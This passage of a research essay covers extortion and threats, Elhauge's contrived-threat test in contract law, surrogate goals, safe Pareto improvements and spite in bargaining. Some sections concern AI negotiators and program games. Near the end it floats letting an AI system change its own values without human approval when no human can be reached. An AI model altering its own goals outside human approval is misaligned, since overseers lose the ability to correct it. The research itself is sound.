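Refusing some of the time only makes sense if Bob has a standard of fairness. Nash's rule for bargains with threats can't serve as that standard, because its result depends on the threats. In the joint venture described earlier, the rule gave Alice 60 of the 100 because she could sabotage Bob at a cost to herself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, from a series on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to the contest over the difference between the two sides' payoffs, in which a player can gain by inventing more effective ways to hurt people.

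The series then looks for a rule without this flaw. One test is to give each player a button that destroys some of the other's payoff. A threat-resistant rule would divide the gains as if there were no buttons, however much each could destroy. Under such a rule, Alice's sabotage should gain her nothing, and she and Bob would take 50 each. The series proposes a rule called the ROSE value, which passes the test when players can pay each other. In the simplest case, where Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, it is provably the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable requirements.

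One reader objected that the rule would ruin honest sellers. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Under the rule, she pays about a cent, because the rule ignores his power to throw the loaf away. The reader suggested that Bob call Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost a dollar, she would then agree to pay $1.01. A rule that ignores the power to withhold things may therefore require people to make deals earlier than they do now.

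Some games have several ROSE solutions, so the players still have to bargain over which one to use. Each extra round of bargaining should leave less to argue about, but a stubborn player could still threaten to ruin everything over the small amount left. The author also found that certain conditional threats got past the rule, then reported a different candidate that resists them but is unfinished. None of these rules can force Alice to accept it, and the author had no argument that sensible agents would arrive at them on their own. Their most immediate use would be to help Bob decide which demands to resist.

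### Refusing together

People who individually commit to refusing threats also protect those who would pay. Suppose Alice can threaten any of 100 people on the terms of Baumann's example but can't tell who would pay. If 70 are committed to refusing, she would lose 50 per threat on average, so she threatens nobody, including the 30 who would have paid. If five of the refusers become willing to pay, she would gain 25 per threat on average and have reason to threaten all 100. The 65 who still refuse could then lose 10,000 each. Each refuser's safety depends on enough others refusing, so a group may want to make refusal binding on its members, as some governments have tried to do with ransom.

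A group can also punish the threatener. According to Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, this works by lowering the ratio of what she can gain to what she can lose. His example is the criminal law against extortion, which he thinks works reasonably well because most people dislike risk. If the group fines Alice 2,000 for pressing the button, she needs victims to pay more than 71% of the time to profit from threatening them, but if they always pay, she never presses it and is never fined. If the group instead fines her for making the threat and catches her one time in four, a fine above 4,000 outweighs a gain of 1,000 even if every victim pays. This requires victims to report threats, and some may be too frightened to do so.

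The joint venture illustrates one reason to share Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt that everyone would accept a lasting ban on threats. Alice's threat of sabotage is worth 10 to her, so she could demand 10 in return for agreeing to a ban. She would then gain as much from the ban as from the threat it was meant to prevent. The others could impose the ban without paying her, but only if they could withstand whatever she threatened in response.

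An early agreement might avoid this. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people don't yet know what they would want after careful reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a common procedure now than later. Groups that don't yet know who will be best at making threats would have a similar reason to ban them. But a group may later discover that it has the most to gain from threats and want to leave. To hold it to the ban, the others would need an enforcer stronger than any single member, and would have to trust that enforcer not to make demands of its own.

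## Values that disregard harm created only as leverage

Even if Bob commits himself to refusing, he still hates what Alice does to the animals after he refuses. He could also protect himself by deciding how to respond to her without counting any harm she causes only to influence him. In the earlier example, the mistreatment lowers his score for the world by 30 and paying her lowers it by 10. If he counts the mistreatment as zero, refusing is the better option, and he doesn't need to bind himself to it. If Alice knows this, she has no reason to make the threat.

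Bob doesn't have to ignore the harm completely. In Baumann's example, pressing the button does 10,000 of damage and costs Alice 500, so by Nash's rule her threat gains her nothing if Bob counts the damage at 5% of its real size or less.

Bob could change his values so that he doesn't mind mistreatment meant as leverage, or he could keep his values and ignore such harm only when deciding whether to concede. Suppose Alice opens the farm anyway, and Bob could free the animals for a trivial sum without giving her anything. He will free them if he has only changed how he responds to demands, but not if he has changed his values.

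In either case Bob needs a way to recognise leverage. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the opposite kind of goal, which makes an agent mind something only if a threat brought it about. That goal also requires telling threats apart from mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. If Bob's test is too broad, he will ignore farms that Alice would have run for profit, and miss the trades that could have closed them. If it is too narrow, she can disguise her threats.

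### Whether it would have happened anyway

The most developed test comes from contract law. When one side obtains an agreement by threatening a legal act, American courts sometimes enforce the agreement and sometimes refuse. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) argues in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* that a single principle explains the difference. A threat is contrived, and therefore coercive, if the threatened act would not have happened had it been impossible to make the threat. If the act would have happened anyway, the statement is only a warning.

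His leading example is a 1902 case in which a group of fishermen agreed in San Francisco to spend the season in Alaska for $50 each, plus two cents per salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company couldn't find replacements in time and had put $150,000 into a cannery, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the raise. Some scholars dispute the court's account of the facts, but if that account is right, the threat was contrived, because the men would have lost their wages and paid their own way home if they had stopped work.

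Elhauge then supposes that another firm had offered them $90. The table leaves out the payment per salmon and assumes, for illustration, that each man's work is worth 300 to the company before his fixed pay.

| Outcome | Each fisherman gets | Company gets per man |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 50 | 250 |
| Raise | 100 | 200 |
| He walks out with no other job | 0 or less | 0 |
| He walks out to the rival firm | 90 | 0 |

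C is the original contract, M is the modified one and T is the threatened act. The company ranks them C > M > T in both situations, because it resists the raise and then accepts it. A fisherman with no other job ranks them M > C > T, so he would have stayed if he couldn't make the threat. With the rival's offer he ranks them M > T > C, so he would have left.

### Why both sides might want threats to fail

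Preventing warnings harms both sides. If courts stopped the man with the rival offer from negotiating a raise, he would leave and get 90 instead of 100, and the company would get nothing instead of 200.

Preventing the contrived threat leaves the men on their original pay, which is better for the company but seems worse for them. Elhauge argues that preventing such threats makes the men better off before anyone signs. A company that expects such threats will offer lower wages, or won't build the cannery, which makes the men's work less valuable. It may also make similar threats itself, and some threats will fail and end in a walkout that hurts everyone.

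A ban on contrived threats also does not block any change that would benefit the two sides taken together. If new terms were worth 80 more to the fishermen and cost the company 30, the fishermen could offer the company 40 to accept them.

The argument about warnings applies equally well to Alice and Bob, but the argument about contrived threats is weaker for them. The company rewards the fishermen in advance for being unable to threaten it. Alice and Bob may have had no earlier dealings, and if she turns up with a demand, his refusal to count the harm she threatens leaves her worse off and gives her nothing in return. She still has reason to accept it, because she may fear threats from others, and because Bob can safely tell her what he cares about if she can't use it against him, which makes honest trade easier.

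Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, whom Elhauge criticises, argue that courts should enforce agreements that people make under credible threats. They start from the options the victim has once the threat exists. Elhauge wants to stop people from making the threat at all, and he points out that a threat can be both credible and contrived. For example, Alice's program that publishes Bob's secret unless he pays will certainly run, but she would never have written it if nobody could pay her to stop it.

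### Which world to compare with

Other writers have used different baselines. According to Elhauge, Thomas Schelling treated a statement as a warning if the speaker would have found the act worthwhile just before making the statement. The philosopher Robert Nozick treated an act as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the expected course of events, where "expected" covers both what was likely and what morality requires. The tests give different results for some versions of Alice's farm.

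| Alice's situation | Elhauge | Schelling | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no use for a farm | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| She first signs a contract that makes it expensive not to open one, purely to pressure Bob | Threat | Warning | Threat |
| She would open one for profit, but doing so is wrong | Warning | Warning | Threat |

The second row is not a criticism of Schelling, who was studying which threats work rather than which ones people should resist. But if Bob used Schelling's baseline, anyone who committed herself before speaking could extort him.

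Elhauge objects to Nozick's treatment of the third row. If courts refuse to enforce a deal that would have prevented a wrong, the wrong happens. If Bob ignored every immoral farm, animals would remain in farms that he could have paid to close. People with different moral views would also apply Nozick's test differently. Alice, for example, may see nothing wrong with the farm.

The philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, also rejects the idea that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. For example, picking your pocket is wrong, but someone who announces that he will do it has mostly helped you guard your wallet. In Anderson's view, a warning reports a situation that exists independently, while a threatener uses power over someone to create a new one. This supports comparing a threat with a world without it, though Anderson is explaining why threats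 wrong people, not when to give in to them.

The baseline also separates extortion from hard bargaining. Someone haggling over a painting can also threaten to walk away, but that would only return the other person to the default, whereas Alice's farm would leave Bob worse off than the default.

People often disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as normal. Soviet leaders could reply that countries were entitled to place missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Elhauge's question is easier to settle than which side's idea of normal is right, because it concerns what would have happened.

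Even so, the question sometimes has no useful answer. Suppose a painting is worth 1,000 to Bob and 100 to everyone else, including its owner, Alice. She would accept just over 100 if she couldn't hold out for more, and he would pay almost 1,000 if he couldn't hold out for less. By this reasoning, any price in between depends on a contrived threat by one side or the other. Elhauge concedes that his test can't determine how to divide such a surplus, and says that courts enforce these bargains because both sides gain. If Bob ignored all pressure of this kind, he would be ignoring ordinary negotiation, so he needs to add the condition that Alice's threat would leave him worse off than the default.

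### What courts do about lawful threats

To escape an agreement in an American court because of duress, a person must show that the threat was improper and left them no reasonable alternative. The *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, counts a threat as improper if the resulting terms are unfair and the threatened act would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the threatener.

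A 1959 New Jersey case closely resembles the example of Alice's farm. A couple had agreed to buy a house in a new development, but decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to a buyer chosen to be undesirable, which would lower the value of the developer's neighbouring land. The court accepted that they could legally sell to anyone, but held that the threat would be wrongful if they made it purely to injure the developer.

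If Elhauge is right, contract law already contains much of the objective definition that Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect is very hard to write. But courts apply it by cancelling what the victim conceded. Since the resale was lawful, the ruling would not help a developer who refused to concede and then saw the resale go ahead. Bob's new values have the same limitation, because they take away Alice's reward without protecting the animals.

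Blackmail is a crime, which looks paradoxical because revealing an embarrassing truth is often legal, and so is asking for money. Elhauge again distinguishes a contrived threat, made by someone who would gain nothing by publishing the secret, from a warning, given by a reporter who was going to publish it anyway. Paying the reporter for silence benefits both sides, but courts may still have reason to reject the deal because it deprives the public of information, especially about crimes.

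### Acquired tastes and mixed motives

Alice could try to defeat the test by acquiring a real liking for cruel farms, so that she would open one even if Bob could never pay her. If Bob considers only what she wants now, he has to count the harm in full. Elhauge avoids this problem in contract cases by treating a threat as contrived if the threatener took on debts or commitments only to make it believable. He notes that people can also work themselves into a rage for the same purpose. Similarly, Bob can ignore Alice's taste because she would not have acquired it if threats were impossible.

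It's hard to say how far back Bob should look when deciding whether a harm was created only as leverage. Suppose Alice grew up in a culture that has admired cruelty for centuries because cruel people got their way. Perhaps nobody there would enjoy cruelty if threats had never worked. But she acquired the taste without thinking of Bob and will open her farm even if he ignores the harm, so ignoring it would leave the animals there and deter nobody. It may be better for Bob to ask whether the harm would have occurred if everyone had always known that he wouldn't respond to it. He would then ignore the harm if Alice had changed herself to get his money, but bargain with her if she was raised to be cruel.

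Harm can also depend on payments without anyone planning it. Suppose photographers who work near certain hotels can sell pictures of adulterous couples to the couples themselves, while photographers who work elsewhere go out of business. Each remaining photographer might truthfully say that he took his pictures for other reasons, but most of the pictures exist because couples pay. Purpose doesn't matter under Elhauge's test, so the couples could treat the pictures as contrived.

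Sometimes the harm might have happened anyway. The divorcing couple could have ended up with an undesirable buyer by selling to the highest bidder. Elhauge still calls their threat contrived because they threatened to make a possible outcome certain, whereas telling the developer the true odds would have been a warning. Bob could therefore count the harm in proportion to its chance of happening without a threat. If Alice was 20% likely to open the farm anyway, he would count 6 of the 30 and refuse to pay 10. If she was 50% likely, he would count 15 and pay.

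This leaves Alice a strong incentive to lie about small differences in profit. If the cruel farm costs a million and earns back all but 500, she wouldn't open it without Bob's money, so he counts its harm as zero. If it would make a profit of 500 instead, he counts the harm in full. She therefore only has to mislead him slightly about the price of meat to make him count all of the harm.

Alice also doesn't have to state a demand. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller describes someone who says he is going home after his friends outvote him on which film to see. He may be threatening to spoil the evening, or he may have remembered that he left the oven on. For Schiller, one sign of a threat is that his friends could do something to stop him leaving, such as changing the film. Similarly, Alice might mention that she is thinking about farming and leave Bob to make the offer.

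Courts deal with the problem of proof by requiring a concrete reason for the threatened act and not accepting anger or spite, which are easy to fake. Elhauge thinks this rule is justified even though courts will sometimes reject a sincere warning. If Bob followed the same rule, he would ignore genuine sadists, and some animals he could have paid to spare would suffer.

Bob could instead ignore any harm that Alice does only because he minds it. He would still count a road that she builds across his land because it's the shortest route, but not one that she would have built elsewhere if he had been indifferent. This rule might seem simpler because it doesn't refer to a world without threats. But it also covers pure spite, where Alice wants nothing from him and his indifference to the harm may deter nobody. And if Alice adopted the rule, she could ignore the loss when Bob turns down an unfair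 split, since he does so only because she wants the money.

Baumann mentions an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that doesn't require judging anyone's motives. An agent could treat all outcomes below some level as equally bad, with the level set so low that the world would almost never reach it unless someone was trying to make it terrible. Nobody could then gain more by threatening something worse than that level. Smaller threats, such as a threat against a single farm, would work as well as before.

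### Suffering that nobody counts

The animals on Alice's farm suffer as much as they would on a farm run for profit. If suffering is bad because of what it is like for whoever suffers, a value system that gives their suffering no weight is mistaken, even if it is useful in negotiations. Disregarding suffering is especially hard to accept for simulated minds created as hostages, because all of their suffering is leverage, so none of it would count.

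The best reply is that judging how good the world is differs from deciding how to respond to an incentive. The court that refused to enforce the fishermen's raise took away the reward for threatening a walkout, without denying that a walkout would have hurt the company. Bob can likewise rate a world with the farm at 70 and still disregard the farm when he considers Alice's demand, because otherwise people would threaten to open more farms.

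That reply justifies changing how Bob responds, but not changing his values, and it works only if ignoring the harm deters people. Like a policy of refusing, ignoring the harm leaves Bob worse off than paying if too many threateners go ahead anyway, which on Alice's terms means more than one in three. Bob can notice this failure and reconsider only if he has kept his values, because if he had really stopped minding the harm, he would count his loss as zero however many farms opened.

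Bob's changed values make his refusal more believable, since he has no motive to give in, but they also remove his reason to check whether refusing helps. For anyone who cares about the animals, it seems safer to keep the original values and adopt a policy of refusing contrived threats.

Excluding something from moral calculation because of its origin has a well-known precedent. The economist John Harsanyi, whose utilitarianism aims to satisfy people's preferences, argued in 1977 that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count. Utilitarians are supposed to act out of goodwill towards everyone, and he thought goodwill towards a person gives us no reason to help that person hurt someone else.

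But Harsanyi leaves out the torturer's enjoyment and counts the victim's pain in full. If Alice acquires a taste for cruelty, his rule stops her pleasure from counting in favour of the farm, but Bob has as much reason as before to pay her to close it. An ordinary extortionist may be indifferent to the animals and want only Bob's money, a desire his rule doesn't exclude. The rule therefore does little against extortion, and it doesn't support disregarding the victims.

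Adopting the new values could also be dangerous. Baumann warns that a change which makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish it, and that they would target whatever the agent cared about before the change. Alice might tell Bob, before he changes his values, that she will open the farm if he does. Baumann allows that such changes may still prove valuable, but this risk is one reason he is interested in surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about without making the threats less profitable.

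## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

The defences so far don't protect the animals if Alice opens her farm anyway. With a surrogate goal, Bob adopts a strong new aversion to something harmless, so that Alice can get as much by threatening to bring it about as by threatening the animals. If he refuses and she carries out the new threat, no animal suffers.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name when he published the first post about it in 2017. In Baumann's example, a woman wants money but cares more about staying alive, and she fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The extortionist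 now threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

### What Bob saves

The platinum sphere would not work in Baumann's button example. It would weigh almost 900 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars, while pressing the button costs Alice 500, so she would keep threatening Bob's money. Bob needs to care about something she can make for about 500. Suppose he comes to mind the existence of a steel ball of an exact size as much as losing his 10,000, and that he still pays nine times out of ten. The following calculation is not Baumann's, but it uses the numbers from his example.

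| Average per threat | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to make the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 850 | 850 |
| Money Bob hands over | 900 | 900 |
| Bob's loss from executed threats, by his original values | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's total loss, by his original values | 1,900 | 900 |

The surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion. Alice has as much reason to threaten Bob as before, and he keeps paying because he now considers the ball as bad as ruin. The goal prevents only the damage she would do the one time in ten when he refuses.

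This protection is worth most to people whose views put separate limits on goods and bads, because even one executed threat could destroy much of the future's value on those views. It does little for someone with a linear view who keeps giving in to threats.

Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences and adopting the surrogate goal first. If Bob pays only a third of the time to deter Alice, anyone who threatens him anyway will ruin him two times out of three. If he already had the surrogate goal, those refusals would not harm anything he originally cared about. If Alice wanted to punish him for becoming harder to extort, she would aim the punishment at the surrogate too.

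Bob could even choose to dread something he would otherwise welcome, such as an animal sanctuary with an unusual floor plan, so that carrying out the threat would do good. Baumann considers this version especially fragile, partly because Bob would have to keep wanting ordinary sanctuaries.

People may already do something similar. Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book serves as a surrogate for concern about the success of a country or religion. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which warriors of the North American Plains peoples won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

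### Negotiators who leave their armies at home

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a negotiator whose judgement it trusts more than its own, and gives the negotiator public instructions. Each negotiator can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so it is always better to have an army, and both countries arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

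The countries could instead tell their negotiators to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as being as bad as the war. Each pair of numbers in the table lists country A's first.

| What the negotiators do | Payoffs with armies | Scores the negotiators use without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B holds back | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
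| A holds back, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. They also assume that the negotiators play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of the scores. Under these assumptions, the negotiators make clashing unarmed demands exactly when they would otherwise have gone to war, and each country then gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing changes in the other three cases.

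The countries can accept the new instructions without knowing how likely war was. If each negotiator would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war was more likely, they gain more. An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on, because if each country is confident that the other will back down, each expects almost 2 and neither will accept a settlement worth 1. Even then, both can accept the new instructions, which don't lower either country's hopes of winning.

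Each country can tell its negotiator to play the modified game if the other side has given matching instructions, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side can gain by giving different instructions, as long as each side's default outcome is at least as good for it as the worst the other could force on it. They also prove that a modified game is safe exactly when its outcomes can be matched to those of the original in a way that never leaves anyone worse off. Deciding whether a game has such a modification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem becomes easy if the negotiators can settle the dispute with invented moves whose real consequences the countries have specified in advance.

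Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone, as Bob does by adopting a surrogate goal. In another example, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource. The first robot always does better by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to score the results as if it were still stealing under guard. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots still disagree about which project to work on, but each owner gains at least 1 unit of payoff whichever projects the robots choose.

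A safe improvement can be worth less than an unsafe one. Suppose one of two players will get 4 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets 4. Each expects 2, so both would prefer to get 3 each for certain. But the player who would have got 4 would be worse off, so the change isn't safe.

### Improving the game without changing anyone's goals

Telling a negotiator to hate a harmless outcome works only if someone can control what the negotiator wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study players who keep their real goals. The players first commit to a specific action for each combination of written moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. If the paper game has the same structure as the original but better payoffs, they should play it the same way and do better.

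Their example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The paper game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each driver gets −2 for a "crash" on paper and 4 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other still gets 5. Because every payoff moves in the same proportion, the drivers have the same incentives in both games.

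They need a way to produce these payoffs. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Nobody would choose this without compensation, since swerving is always better. But when the first driver dares on paper and the second swerves, the second can concede on the road and the first can pay 3 in compensation, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3.

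Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out when safe improvements of this kind exist if players can also destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the paper game. Destroying payoff can help because raising one player's payoff sometimes also raises the other's, which would spoil the match with the original game unless the other player destroys the extra. With outside buyers, safe improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. In randomly generated games, the new methods produced more and larger improvements than earlier ones, especially when the players could pay each other.

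Other extensions relax different parts of the theory. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify after the fact. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who must choose which of two games others will play, without knowing how they would play either.

### Programs that renegotiate

A safe improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if they all adopt it, but someone might still refuse in order to keep bargaining power. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when each player would choose a safe improvement out of self-interest. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer, they assume that players have estimates of what others will do. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program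 before it acts.

In one example, two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. Each person may tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot, believing the other will probably give way.

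A program that renegotiates first works out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs. If that outcome would be wasteful, and the other program also renegotiates and proposes the same improvement, both switch to the improvement. Otherwise each sticks to its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never do worse, by their own estimates, if they add renegotiation to whatever program they were going to use. The proof assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

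The players could still disagree about which improvement to choose, just as they did about the slots. The main theorem partly solves this problem. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Under similar assumptions, the players will always be willing to renegotiate far enough for each to get at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Here that is 1 each, which they can get by meeting in slot 3. The first person can safely offer this because the second would get no more from slot 3 than from giving way completely, and so has no reason to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions can't guarantee anything better.

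Their result suggests another way for Alice and Bob to limit the damage. Suppose they can avoid destruction only if Bob pays 1,000 or Alice drops her demand. The lowest payoffs they could have without destruction are then 9,000 for Bob and 10,000 for Alice. If Bob refuses and Alice is committed to pressing the button, he could instead burn 1,000 of his money and she could get nothing from him. Neither would be better off than if they had given way, but they would destroy 1,000 instead of 10,500.

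### Why Alice would threaten the ball

If making the ball costs Alice exactly as much as pressing the button, she has no reason to change her threat. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the ball should cost slightly less, and that Bob should be just as likely to pay when she threatens to make it. If the ball costs 490, she earns 851 on average instead of 850.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that Alice may know things about her costs that Bob doesn't. Suppose pressing the button really costs her only 300. She then makes 870 on average by threatening to press it, so she ignores the ball. Bob could choose a ball that costs 290, but if the button does cost 500, this makes him easier to extort, because Alice would profit from threatening him if he gave in more than 22% of the time, instead of 33%. Bob has to decide how much easier to make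 extortion in order to draw threats to the ball.

Alice also has to believe that Bob minds the ball. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is only pretending and would never pay to prevent it. Even if the ball costs her nothing, she then expects to collect 810 by threatening to make it, which is less than the 850 she makes with the button. In this example, she does better by threatening to make a free ball only if her doubt is below about 6%.

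Alice may naturally doubt that Bob has the surrogate goal, because people judge what others value by watching what they do. Bob visibly looks after his money, but a good surrogate goal doesn't affect his behaviour until somebody threatens him. He could prove that he minds the ball by spending money to prevent such balls, but Baumann sees this as a waste that Bob should weigh against the protection he gains. Bob should probably announce the change before he makes it, because afterwards he has a reason to hide the new goal from people who could threaten it. Baumann hopes that the problem will be smaller for AI systems, because their makers could give them surrogate goals from the start and let others inspect them. If Alice doesn't believe Bob, he is no worse off than before, because he still cares about his money and she still threatens that.

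Some threateners want to do the real harm. If seeing Bob ruined is worth 100 to Alice, the net cost to her of pressing the button falls from 500 to 400, and she will switch to the ball only if it costs less than that. If it is worth 600, she gains 100 by pressing the button and would not switch even if the ball were free. A reputation for ruthlessness has the same effect if she can gain it only by doing real damage.

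A threat to kill Bob can also frighten his relatives, who may help pay the ransom. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat will frighten them all, and the threatener may go back to threatening Bob's life. If unrelated people share one surrogate goal, each becomes a target of threats meant for the others. Baumann would like people with similar goals to choose similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how they could coordinate on a rule for this. Some might also break the rule, for example by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

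### Minding the ball too much

A surrogate goal may lead Bob to neglect everything else while trying to prevent the ball. If he fears the ball as much as ruin, he may hire guards for steelworks or campaign against ball bearings, and a prankster who wants nothing from him can terrify him. Baumann's simplest remedy is for Bob to choose a surrogate goal about something so specific that it practically never occurs unless somebody makes a threat. A better remedy is to make the goal dormant, so that Bob cares about the ball only if it results from a threat, but he then has to recognise threats.

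Bob's aversion should also grow with the size of the ball, so that a threatener who wants to frighten him more can threaten to make a bigger one. If he minds only whether the ball exists, the threatener will threaten his money as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that such goals are unstable. Once Bob really minds the ball, he has the same reason to protect himself from threats to make it as he had to protect his money. He might therefore adopt a second surrogate goal to shield the first, and then a third, or delete the goal so that nobody can use it against him. Baumann replies that Bob could also care about keeping his new goals, but admits that it isn't clear how to arrange this without blocking changes that Bob would later have good reason to make. If Bob followed updateless decision theory, he wouldn't need to change his goals. He could take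 threats to make the ball seriously because that is the best policy.

### When refusing becomes harmless

The calculation of Bob's savings assumed that he would pay as often as before. But he may pay less often if whoever sets his policy knows that refusing now leads only to a steel ball. Bob may decide to pay nine times out of ten if he chooses his policy while he still fears for his money. If he first arranges for Alice to threaten the ball, and then chooses a policy according to his original values, he has no reason ever to pay. Alice would then lose 490 every time she threatened to make the ball, so she would go back to threatening to press the button.

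This can happen without anyone intending it. If many people send out agents with surrogate goals, those whose agents happen to refuse more often will keep more of their money, and others will copy them. Vojtěch Kovařík made this his main objection in a 2021 formal analysis. He argued that surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements work fully as intended only if everyone chooses their policies as if these tools didn't exist. He expected them to help in some settings, but not to stop most threats that would otherwise be carried out.

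In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might reassure Alice. Under participation independence, Bob would be as likely to give in as if Alice had refused to switch to the ball. Under foreknowledge independence, he would be as likely to give in as if he had known, before choosing his policy, that she would refuse. A negotiator can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, he may demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part in a safe improvement, but may have chosen 60% instead of 50% only because he expected the other side to take part. The Center doesn't know which condition people would insist on. Foreknowledge independence has the advantage that if the other side never takes part, the negotiator demands no more than he would have anyway.

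Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the justification. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than Bob's default doesn't show that it is better than every other policy. Perhaps Bob should refuse all threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid choosing a default, because their players can add renegotiation to any program. Another possible answer is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then consider whether to make other commitments.

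### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to solve

The Center treats several assumptions behind DiGiovanni and colleagues' result as open questions. One is that the players commit independently, since Alice might announce her commitment first to influence Bob's. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds in that case, but wants to confirm it.

Another is that nobody punishes those who are willing to renegotiate. The argument is that if Bob offers a fallback only to people who don't bargain harder because of it, anyone who does bargain harder loses it. But Alice may notice only that Bob's program uses safe improvements, and make tougher demands of everyone who uses them. The published algorithm also offers its fallback too freely, so the other side has little to lose by pushing harder. The Center thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed that the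 fix works.

The players also have to verify what others would have done in different circumstances. Before Alice agrees to threaten the ball, she wants to know that Bob would have been no more likely to pay if she had insisted on threatening to press the button. She might learn this by reading his program, but few real negotiators can offer this kind of proof. The Center wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem. If Bob gave an agent the surrogate goal and left every decision to it, Alice might only have to check that he had done so.

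This may work only if the surrogate goal comes before any other commitment about bargaining. Bob knows that the ball is harmless, so if he sets the agent's policy in advance, he has nothing to lose by making it refuse too often. An agent that minds the ball does have something to lose. If the Center concludes that the order matters in this way, getting the timing right will be urgent.

The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without outside help. But it worries that people or early systems could accidentally rule them out through crude, hasty commitments or sensible rules with unforeseen effects. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the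 system cannot reach any human.

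## Spite, sadism and malevolence in experiments, surveys and history

In most of the examples so far, Alice harms Bob only to get something from him. But some people want others to be worse off for its own sake, and will accept a loss themselves to make it happen. This is spite, and it can stop two sides from reaching a deal even if neither makes a threat.

### What spite does to a bargain

The following simple model is an illustration and doesn't come from the studies discussed below. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide a gain however they like if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. Alice gets x and Bob gets y. She values the result at x − a₁y and he values it at y − a₂x, where a₁ and a₂ are their spite weights. If a₁ is 0.5, Alice would give up as much as 50 cents to make Bob lose a dollar.

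Failure scores 0 for both, so Alice accepts a deal only if x ≥ a₁y, and Bob only if y ≥ a₂x. Together these conditions imply x ≥ a₁a₂x, so a deal can give Alice something only if a₁a₂ is at most 1. The smallest share of the gain Alice will accept is a₁/(1 + a₁), and Bob's smallest is a₂/(1 + a₂). These shares add up to more than the whole exactly when a₁a₂ is above 1.

In Fearon's example, two states dispute 100 dollars. War is worth 30 to each of them in money, so by keeping the peace they gain 40 to divide.

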